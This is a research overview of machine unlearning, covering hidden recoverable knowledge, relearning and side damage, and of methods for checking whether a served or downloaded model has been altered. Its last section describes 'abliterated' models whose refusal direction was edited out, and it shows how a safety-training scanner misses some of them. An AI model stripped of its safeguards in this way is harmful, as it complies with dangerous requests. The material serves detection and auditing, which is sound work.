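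They first proved that an answer can be invisible at the output and present just before it. Let $r$ be the final hidden state, so that the logits are $Wr + b$. If moving $r$ in some direction $v$ adds the same constant to every logit, the probabilities don't change, and the model can store a secret $S$ along $v$ without revealing it. More generally, suppose that a unit step along $v$ changes the logits by at most $\varepsilon$, apart from a shared constant. Under some assumptions about the noise,

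$$\text{information in the next token} \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad \text{information in } r \ge \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),$$

where $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each value of the secret, $N$ measures how spread out these positions are, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. Only the output bound contains $\varepsilon$, so an unlearning method can push it to zero without removing anything from $r$.

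In real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new unembedding matrix for each layer, as a decoder, on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%. They used three benchmarks: TOFU (facts about invented authors), MUSE-News (news articles) and WMDP (questions about hazardous knowledge, here in biology). On all three, the decoders recovered more of the forgotten information than the models' own answers did. After unlearning with NPO, one model gave 2004 as the year of a stag party mentioned in the news, but a decoder at layer 28 of 31 gave the correct year, 2005.

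The results depended heavily on the choice of decoder. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a model unlearned with RMU scored 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while models unlearned with NPO and its variant SimNPO scored about 42%. RMU had also looked good in earlier tests with linear probes. But when the decoders had to write out an answer, they extracted the most information from the RMU model.

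A new unembedding for a 7-billion-parameter model has over 100 million weights, so it can learn a lot from its training questions. Testing on separate questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the decoder may still learn what typical answers look like. The invented authors provide the strongest evidence, since their details are hard to guess. Even there, a high decoder score has to be compared with the score for a model that never saw the material. Reisizadeh and colleagues used the original model as their reference instead.

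### The retrained model as a control

Image classifiers take little enough compute to retrain that this control is practical, and the results show how much it matters. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget one class of images from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) or CIFAR-100 (a hundred). They then froze the features and trained a new linear probe on all classes, including the forgotten one. In the table, NegGrad+ is gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set.

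| Accuracy on the forgotten class | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, new probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |

A probe score is evidence of hidden memory only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's score, shown in the last row. A network that has never seen a cat can still separate cats from other animals, because it has learned about fur, ears and outlines from the other classes. The random-label model's score exceeds the retrained model's by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on CIFAR-100, where the retrained model scored highest.

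Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used a probe that involves less new learning. They averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and checked whether other images of that class lay closest to this average. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 93% of the images after random-label unlearning but only 41.5% after retraining, a far clearer gap than with the linear probe. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 27.4% and 25.5%, too close to the 22.4% from an untrained network for the test to show whether any trace of the class remains.

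Gao and colleagues also provide direct evidence that the usual scores can't detect suppression. When they applied random-label unlearning to the final layer alone, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 0% and accuracy on the rest was 93.4%, slightly better than when they trained the whole network, even though all the features were still those of the original model. Habbati and colleagues found that in a full update on CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient fell in the later layers. But when they froze the last block and the classifier, unlearning could still remove the class from the outputs while a linear probe could still find it, so suppression doesn't depend on changing those final layers.

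Retraining a large language model is rarely possible, so Yamashita and colleagues use the original model's response to unknown names as a substitute for a retrained model's response. This is a sensible way to test whether the unlearned model still recognises a person, but it can't show whether each fact about that person has gone.

### Suppression in a network with known features

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network small enough to trace what happens to a suppressed feature. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, which shared an axis with another feature but pointed the opposite way.

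With the compression step fixed, a threshold mostly hid B. Each output is $\max(0, s + b)$, where $s$ is a score and $b$ a constant. If $s$ is 0.4 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent, a constant of −0.5 makes both outputs zero. Raising the constant to −0.2 makes the output 0.2 when B is present and 0 when it is absent. Restoring B's old constant raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.51 to 0.82, which was only a partial recovery. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

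Samanta and colleagues also tried taking the absolute value of the hidden score. This made B's output larger but produced an even stronger response to inputs without B. A recovery test therefore needs examples that should produce no response.

When they also trained the compression step, the old constant no longer helped, and a linear probe found almost no trace of B (an AUC of 0.51). A more flexible decision-tree probe still reached 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the hidden numbers reduced that probe to chance, so some trace of B remained, but it was faint.

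Training only the other 15 outputs also shrank B's contribution from 0.2 to 0.0025, because B's signal was disturbing the other reconstructions. When B never occurred in the training inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2. Xu and colleagues, however, found that training language models on retained data brought forgotten abilities back. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that their result carries over to language models, and this difference is a good reason not to assume it does.

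### Side damage that general benchmarks miss

The same toy network illustrates side damage, since deleting the shared axis would remove both features. Xu and colleagues measured how unlearning affected several of Yi-6B's abilities.

| Yi-6B | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.1% | 39.6% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, low learning rate | 69.5% | 12.3% | 14.4% |
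| Gradient ascent with KL penalty, 6 requests, high learning rate | 68.3% | 2.0% | 41.5% |
| NPO, 6 requests, high learning rate | 71.7% | 24.7% | 59.4% |

Someone who tested only CommonsenseQA would have found a loss of under five points in every case. As with pruned models, multiple-choice scores fell only slightly while the ability to write out a calculation collapsed. The 2026 paper *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* similarly reports fragile complex reasoning but only a slight decline on a general benchmark in models that process images and text.

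Side damage can also be confined to particular questions. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research in which words from the forget set became triggers that made the model's answers worse when they appeared in harmless questions. A retain set that never mentions the forgotten subject would not reveal this damage.

High accuracy on the retain set can hide internal changes. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained an image classifier ten times without one class to see how much retrained models normally differ. They then compared how the average activation shifted during retraining and during unlearning. A method called SCRUB kept 99.0% accuracy on the retained classes, but the cosine between its shift for those classes and the retraining shift was −0.28, which is closer to perpendicular than to opposite. A further retrained model had a cosine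 of 0.54. SCRUB therefore didn't reproduce retraining, though a different shift isn't necessarily harmful.

### Does a larger model forget less?

A larger model might store the same fact in more places, making it harder to remove. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that unlearning became harder as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* also reports weaker erasure in LLaVA-1.5-13B than in the 7B version. It attributes the difference to redundant storage, but comparing the two sizes can't establish the cause.

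By contrast, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that models of different sizes reproduced similar amounts of the forget set after unlearning, and that the larger ones kept more of their other abilities. But models with similar outputs may still retain different amounts of the forget set. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that gradient ascent made larger models worse at answering questions about the targeted facts while they kept more of the corresponding biographical information.

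How much suppressed knowledge can be recovered also depends on the subject. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that less knowledge about Harry Potter could be recovered from larger models after either unlearning method. For politicians, more could be recovered from larger models after one of the methods, but that method had hardly worked on the largest model, lowering its accuracy only from 55.5% to 50.6%.

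*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) compared models of different sizes from two families that process images and text. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL retained the least about the targeted people, but its accuracy on the retain set, the data it was supposed to remember, fell to 64%. The 4-billion version had 94% accuracy on that set but retained more about the targeted people. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on the forgotten attributes was 42.4% at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, but two other measures of identity information were higher in the larger model.

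None of these comparisons shows a consistent effect of model size. They also don't remove the same amount of knowledge from each model before testing recovery, which was necessary to measure self-repair fairly.

### Methods designed to resist relearning

Several recent methods are designed to make forgetting last. In one of them, PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues train decoders to extract the forget set from several layers while training the model to make those decoders fail. They compared PARS with SAM, a version of NPO that searches for weights where small changes do little to undo the forgetting. The table shows scores on MUSE-News before and after fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set.

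| | Verbatim recall, before and after relearning | Knowledge of the articles, before and after | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3, 41.5 | 41.3, 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0, 41.3 | 42.3, 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9, 26.8 | 40.1, 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS clearly resists relearning better than SAM, but the model still recovers much of the text. PARS improves on SAM in verbatim recall by 35%, not the 61% given in the paper's summary. With all three methods, the model also loses about a quarter of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

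PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 on TOFU after relearning, compared with 26.7 for the original model. The model unlearned with PARS could still produce forgotten answers when sampled repeatedly. PARS reduced leakage from 26.7 to 13.0 with one answer per question, but only from 84.3 to 73.7 with 64 sampled answers.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared its method, DareU, with a retrained model. This is feasible on TOFU because models learn about the benchmark's invented authors only during fine-tuning. Models treated with DareU relearned the forgotten answers more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than the retrained model. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting and retaining on one part of TOFU, as judged by another language model. It is still vulnerable to relearning, as is PDU, an older method that uses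 constrained optimization to balance the two goals.

High learning rates can make forgetting more durable, but they can also damage knowledge the model is meant to keep. When Xu and colleagues applied PDU at the highest rate, relearning raised accuracy on the forget set to only 41%, compared with 72% at a medium rate. Unlearning at the highest rate also left accuracy on the retain set at 5%, and it recovered only to 55%, ten points below the original.

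For image classifiers, Gao and colleagues tie each class's output weights to the average features of that class, so that the model can't forget by changing the output weights alone. With the unlearning method UNSIR, this cut the probe score for a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31%. The removal was strong, but the model no longer resembled a network retrained without the class, which scored 77%. The technique doesn't work with every unlearning method, because with random labels the model's output was still 81% accurate on the forgotten class.

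### What a claim of deletion would need

A developer first has to specify what unlearning was meant to remove. The goal may be to remove the influence of certain documents, a fact that many documents contain, or a dangerous ability, and a model can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. If a fact also appears in the retain set, the data the developer chose to keep, then even a model retrained from scratch on only that data will still contain the fact.

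The developer then needs a reference model that was never trained on the material, ideally several with different random seeds. Where retraining is impossible, the developer can fine-tune the model on invented facts and then unlearn them. This test has a known answer because the model before fine-tuning can serve as the reference. Success on invented facts is weaker evidence that unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining, which has usually appeared many more times in the training data.

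Both models should go through the same tests. These should include many sampled answers, linear and more flexible decoders at several layers, and relearning with increasing amounts of data, scored on facts that the relearning data don't contain. What counts is the difference

$$\text{excess recovery} = \text{recovery}(\text{unlearned}) - \text{recovery}(\text{reference}) .$$

In the test with five images, random-label unlearning had an excess of about 52 points on CIFAR-10. The excess on CIFAR-100 was about 2 points, but this was not evidence of deletion, because the test barely distinguished a trained network from an untrained one. A small excess is meaningful only if the same test gives a large excess for the original model.

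The same report should include tests for side damage, using questions close to the forgotten subject, harmless questions that share its vocabulary, and tasks that require long written answers. Passing every test shows only that a model resists a stated amount of effort to recover the forgotten material. Yong and colleagues note a similar limit in their comparison with ten retrained models, which can detect a difference when a result falls outside the normal range but can't prove that the data are gone when it falls within it.

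## Can output tests tell that a model has been altered?

A developer who has just used unlearning on a model knows that the model has changed and wants to find out what the change did, but someone who downloads a model or pays a provider to run one may not know whether it has changed. They may want to check whether the weights are the approved ones, whether the provider is running the approved model, or whether a known change matters. Whether output tests can answer these questions depends on what the user has access to.

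| | The files | The activations | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the approved weights? | A hash detects any change | A mismatch with a trusted copy can reveal a change | Different outputs can reveal a change, but matching ones don't rule it out |
| Is the provider running the approved model? | Useful only if trusted hardware certifies which file is running | Strong evidence within a few tokens | Strong evidence if the customer can replay the outputs, weaker otherwise |
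| Does a known change matter? | No evidence | Clues about what to test | Direct evidence, but only for the abilities tested |

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The publisher of a model can hash the weight file and sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, then hash their own copy and check that the two hashes match.

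Being able to check one piece at a time helps with very large files. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure for this, a Merkle tree. It hashes each piece, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on up to a single root. With two branches at each level and about a million pieces, proving that a piece belongs to the tree takes only 20 additional hashes.

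A valid signature shows who approved a file and that the file hasn't changed since. If the model was already damaged when the publisher signed it, the signature will still be valid.

A hash also can't show how much a change matters. Deleting the super weight from Llama-7B makes the model produce gibberish, while changing the last bit of an unimportant weight has no noticeable effect, but both cause a hash mismatch. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, points out that hashes also reject legitimate variants, such as quantized copies or files in another format. A publisher can sign each variant it approves, but not those that other people make.

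Hashing a model's weights can't detect faults in the software that runs them, and such faults can make even the right weights give the wrong outputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's inference service that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went undetected for weeks.

### Benchmark scores as evidence of integrity

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't hash its weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested one remedy, a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated part of the processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. It reduced the throughput of a Llama 3 8B server by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15% with a single request. But the provider has to offer it, someone has to publish the correct hashes, and the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

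Most customers see only a model's outputs, and benchmark scores are a poor way to tell whether the model has been altered. When Cai and colleagues rounded Llama 3 70B to 8 bits, its MMLU score fell from 78.2% to 77.8%, and its score on a difficult science test rose from 29.6% to 33.2%. Llama 3 8B lost five points on a mathematics benchmark, but a customer wouldn't know in advance which benchmark would reveal the change.

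If a customer treats the two MMLU scores as independent samples, detecting a gap of 0.33 points with 80% probability would take about 250,000 questions per model, and MMLU has about 14,000. Counting flips would take fewer questions, but the answers also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random they are. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a low score may be due to that setting rather than the weights.

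Comparing tokens is much more informative because a single response contains hundreds of them, but requiring whole responses to match is too strict. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers, asking for the most probable token at every step. No response exactly matched the one from their own copy of the same model. Tiny numerical differences can change one token, and the model then chooses every later token based on different text.

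### Replay with a shared seed

Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in November 2025, avoids this problem by checking each token given the provider's own preceding tokens. It relies on a common sampling method in which the software adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. The random seed determines the noise, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce it.

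The check works as follows:

1. The provider generates a response with an agreed model, seed and sampling settings.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the response into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits $\ell$ at every position, which is faster than generating the text again.
3. At each position, the verifier recreates the noise $g$ and finds the token $\hat t$ with the highest value of $\ell_i + T g_i$, where $T$ is the temperature.
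4. The verifier compares $\hat t$ with the provider's token $t^*$ by calculating the margin
$$\delta = \big(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\big) - \big(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\big),$$
which is zero if the tokens are the same.
5. The verifier caps very large margins, averages over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

Suppose the trusted copy gives "big" a logit of 5.0 and "large" 4.6, and the noise adds 0.30 and 0.65. The totals are 5.30 and 5.25, so the trusted copy picks "big". If the provider's model gives "large" 4.7 instead, its total is 5.35 and the provider outputs "large". The margin is only 0.05, and a slightly different order of additions could have had the same effect, so one mismatch is weak evidence that the model has been altered.

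Many mismatches are much stronger evidence of alteration than a few. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, about 98% of tokens matched when an honest provider split the model across several GPUs, and 93% matched after rounding to 4 bits. In 300 tokens, the split model would produce about six mismatches and the rounded one about 21. Token-DiFR also uses the size of each mismatch.

The table shows how well the scores separate altered batches of tokens from unaltered ones in this model, measured by AUC. The "strict" columns give the AUC over only those thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 still means chance. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens.

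| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache | 8-bit cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but it needs more tokens to keep false alarms rare. Subtler changes take thousands of tokens to detect. The strict test couldn't detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 even after 10,000 tokens, because the unaltered runs came from different kinds of GPU and already varied too much. A few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software.

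### A harmless difference that looks worse than a real one

Detection depends heavily on how much variation counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B with HuggingFace software instead of vLLM, which the verifier used. The table compares this run with the 4-bit model. The sampling settings rule out very improbable tokens, so the trusted copy sometimes excludes a token that the provider chose.

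| | Unaltered weights, different software | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that match | 95% | 93% |
| Average margin, without excluded tokens | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Excluded tokens | 0.24% | 1.14% |

Judged by the average margin, the honest run looks slightly worse than the rounded model. Now suppose that the verifier counts each excluded token as a margin of 3. The averages become

$$0.9976\times 0.06 + 0.0024\times 3 \approx 0.067, \qquad 0.9886\times 0.05 + 0.0114\times 3 \approx 0.084 ,$$

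and the rounded model looks worse. The ranking depends on how the verifier treats about one token in a hundred.

Karvonen and colleagues decided that the HuggingFace run differed too much to count as harmless and left it out of their main results for this model. That is defensible, because a customer may care about the software as well as the weights. But a verifier who accepts both programs shouldn't expect the paper's detection rates.

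Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when most providers are honest. If 10 of 1,000 providers serve altered models, a test that catches all 10 and has a 1% false alarm rate will also flag about 10 of the 990 honest ones, so about half of its alarms will be false. Retesting the flagged providers removes false alarms caused by an unlucky batch of tokens, but an honest provider with unusual software will probably fail every time.

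### Activation fingerprints

If two models choose the same token, Token-DiFR learns nothing from it, although their activations may differ. Activation-DiFR compares the activations directly. Sending a vector of several thousand numbers for every token would be expensive, so the provider multiplies each activation vector $a$ by a random matrix $P$ and sends only the result, perhaps eight numbers. The verifier does the same with the trusted copy's activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance

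$$d = \|Pa - P\hat a\| .$$

A random projection approximately preserves distances, so a large difference between the activations usually remains detectable. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit rounding with an AUC of 0.9997 (0.985 in the strict test). The method needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC, an earlier method that records the largest activations. It also needs no shared seed for sampling, but the provider has to record and send the fingerprints.

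Unlike CKA, these fingerprints change under rotations, even rotations that leave every output the same. This sensitivity is useful for checking a model's identity, but it is another reason not to treat a mismatch as damage.

### What replay cannot establish

Replay compares a provider's model with a reference, so it can't show that the reference is any good. It also requires the weights, so outsiders can't check a model whose weights are secret. A company can check its own service this way, and customers can check providers of open models.

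Token-DiFR tests whether the tokens fit the agreed model and sampling procedure. Activation-DiFR tests only the model's internal computation, so it can't confirm that the provider sampled the text properly. Both cover only the requests that the verifier checks, and testing a batch of thousands of tokens can't establish that every response in it was correct. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

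Few providers let customers control the seed in a way they can reproduce. Customers can already use Token-DiFR for spot checks at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise, but they can't learn much from these checks about responses at other temperatures. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to those of the unrounded model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their divergence.

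### Statistical tests without a shared seed

Without the seed, a customer can only test whether the responses seem to come from the right probability distribution. The simplest test averages the negative log-probability that a trusted copy of the model assigns to the provider's tokens. For changes such as quantization, this test needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR. The average also varies with the subject, since some text is more predictable.

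Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of responses without using any probabilities. They count the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token, and call this count $k$. With $y, y'$ for two responses from the trusted model and $z, z'$ for two from the provider, they estimate

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)] ,$$

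leaving aside a normalization. If responses from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and responses from different sources agree at 10, the result is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. It should be close to zero if the two distributions are the same. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, they repeat the calculation with pairs of samples that both come from the trusted model.

With about ten responses to each of 25 prompts, a test by Gao and colleagues had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization and watermarking. Using prompts about Wikipedia articles, it also detected fine-tuning on computer code after only 42 training steps. Even narrow training can shift a model's probabilities on unrelated text, so a customer doesn't have to guess which ability has changed. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for Llama models in summer 2024, the outputs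 of 11 differed from those of the published weights.

Cai and colleagues found the test less sensitive. It detected 8-bit rounding less than 20% of the time in smaller models. In larger ones, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the responses came from the rounded copy.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses the trusted copy's probabilities as well. For each prompt, it compares one response from the provider with about 100 from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the provider's response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test can't reliably detect 8-bit rounding.

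Text classifiers give mixed results. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier almost perfectly separated 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 3 70B from the original, but failed on the 8B model. But Cai and colleagues found that more sophisticated classifiers couldn't recognise an 8-bit copy of a 70B Llama model. The simple classifier's results may be quite noisy, because its AUC on two nearly identical versions of the 70B model was 0.37 when it should have been 0.5.

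### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers use different temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repetition, and all of these change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for this. It scores each response by how surprising its tokens are to the claimed model,

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}} ,$$

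where $s_t$ is the negative log-probability of token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that the model itself would predict for it. The test then chooses the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, which absorbs shifts that affect all responses. Finally, it counts the responses that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, chance alone would produce only about 0.3 of these in 200 responses. The actual threshold comes from running the claimed model in 16 to 19 acceptable configurations.

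The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same calibration, adapted versions of the rank test and the MMD test detected nothing in the short-response experiments. They would probably do better if the customer knew the provider's settings.

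The hardest case to detect was an older model of the same size and family. With ordinary user settings, the test caught it 69% of the time when one provider served it and 0% when its own developer did. *API-TAIL* also treats some changes in numerical precision as acceptable, so it tests for a different model rather than for rounding. Allowing more variation reduces false alarms but makes real changes easier to miss.

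### Changes to safety training

Some people alter open models specifically so that they answer harmful requests. Messenger developed a scanner that looks for such changes in the activations. It uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three safety concepts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The scanner finds the direction $v$ between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, then measures

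$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s} ,$$

where each $\mu$ is an average position along $v$ and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation.

Tier 1 needs no reference model. A separation above 3.5 passes, one between 2.0 and 3.5 triggers a warning, and one below 2.0 is critical. Tier 2 compares the model with a trusted original. The cosine similarity between their directions must be above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%.

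Messenger tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 20 harmful requests each. The results suggest four classes of change. Two of the examples are "abliterated" models, meaning someone edited them to remove the direction associated with refusing.

| Change | Example | Separation | Similarity to the original direction | Compliance with harmful requests |
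|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training missing or removed | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Separation reduced and direction rotated | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Direction rotated, separation intact | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Behaviour changed, both intact | DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Preserved | 97% |

Tier 1 catches only the first two of the four examples. Messenger says that Tier 2 catches the abliterated Gemma, but the model's similarity of 0.83 and 15% change in separation are both within the stated limits. Its similarity falls to 0.70 in some layers, so a stricter rule might catch it, but that rule would also need testing on harmless variants. Neither tier catches DarkIdol.

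Messenger tested the scanner on each of 14 models, using Tier 1 thresholds set on the other 13, and the scanner classified 10 correctly (71%). Fourteen models are too few to estimate error rates for the thousands of altered models online. The measurements are also imprecise. For 26 of the 42 combinations of model and concept, the 95% confidence interval included the passing threshold of 3.5.

In one of the four errors, the scanner rated Mistral's official instruction-tuned model as critical, with a separation of 1.39. This was a useful safety warning, because the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests, but it would have been a false alarm if the scanner were meant to detect whether someone had altered the model.

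A passing result from the scanner also doesn't establish that the weights are unchanged. Rounding Llama 3.1 8B's weights to 4 bits changed the separation by at most 4.4%, although rounding can damage many SAE features and Token-DiFR easily detects it.

### From detecting a change to judging it

A large difference in outputs does not always mean a large loss of ability. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with the difference in accuracy on a programming benchmark and found only a moderate relationship ($R^2 = 0.39$). In some cases, both versions failed nearly every problem but in different ways, so the distance was large even though accuracy hardly differed.

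To find out whether a known change matters, someone has to test the abilities the model needs for its intended use. DarkIdol passed both tiers of the scanner, but a test with only 20 harmful requests showed that it complied with 97% of them, compared with 57% for the official Llama 3.1 8B.
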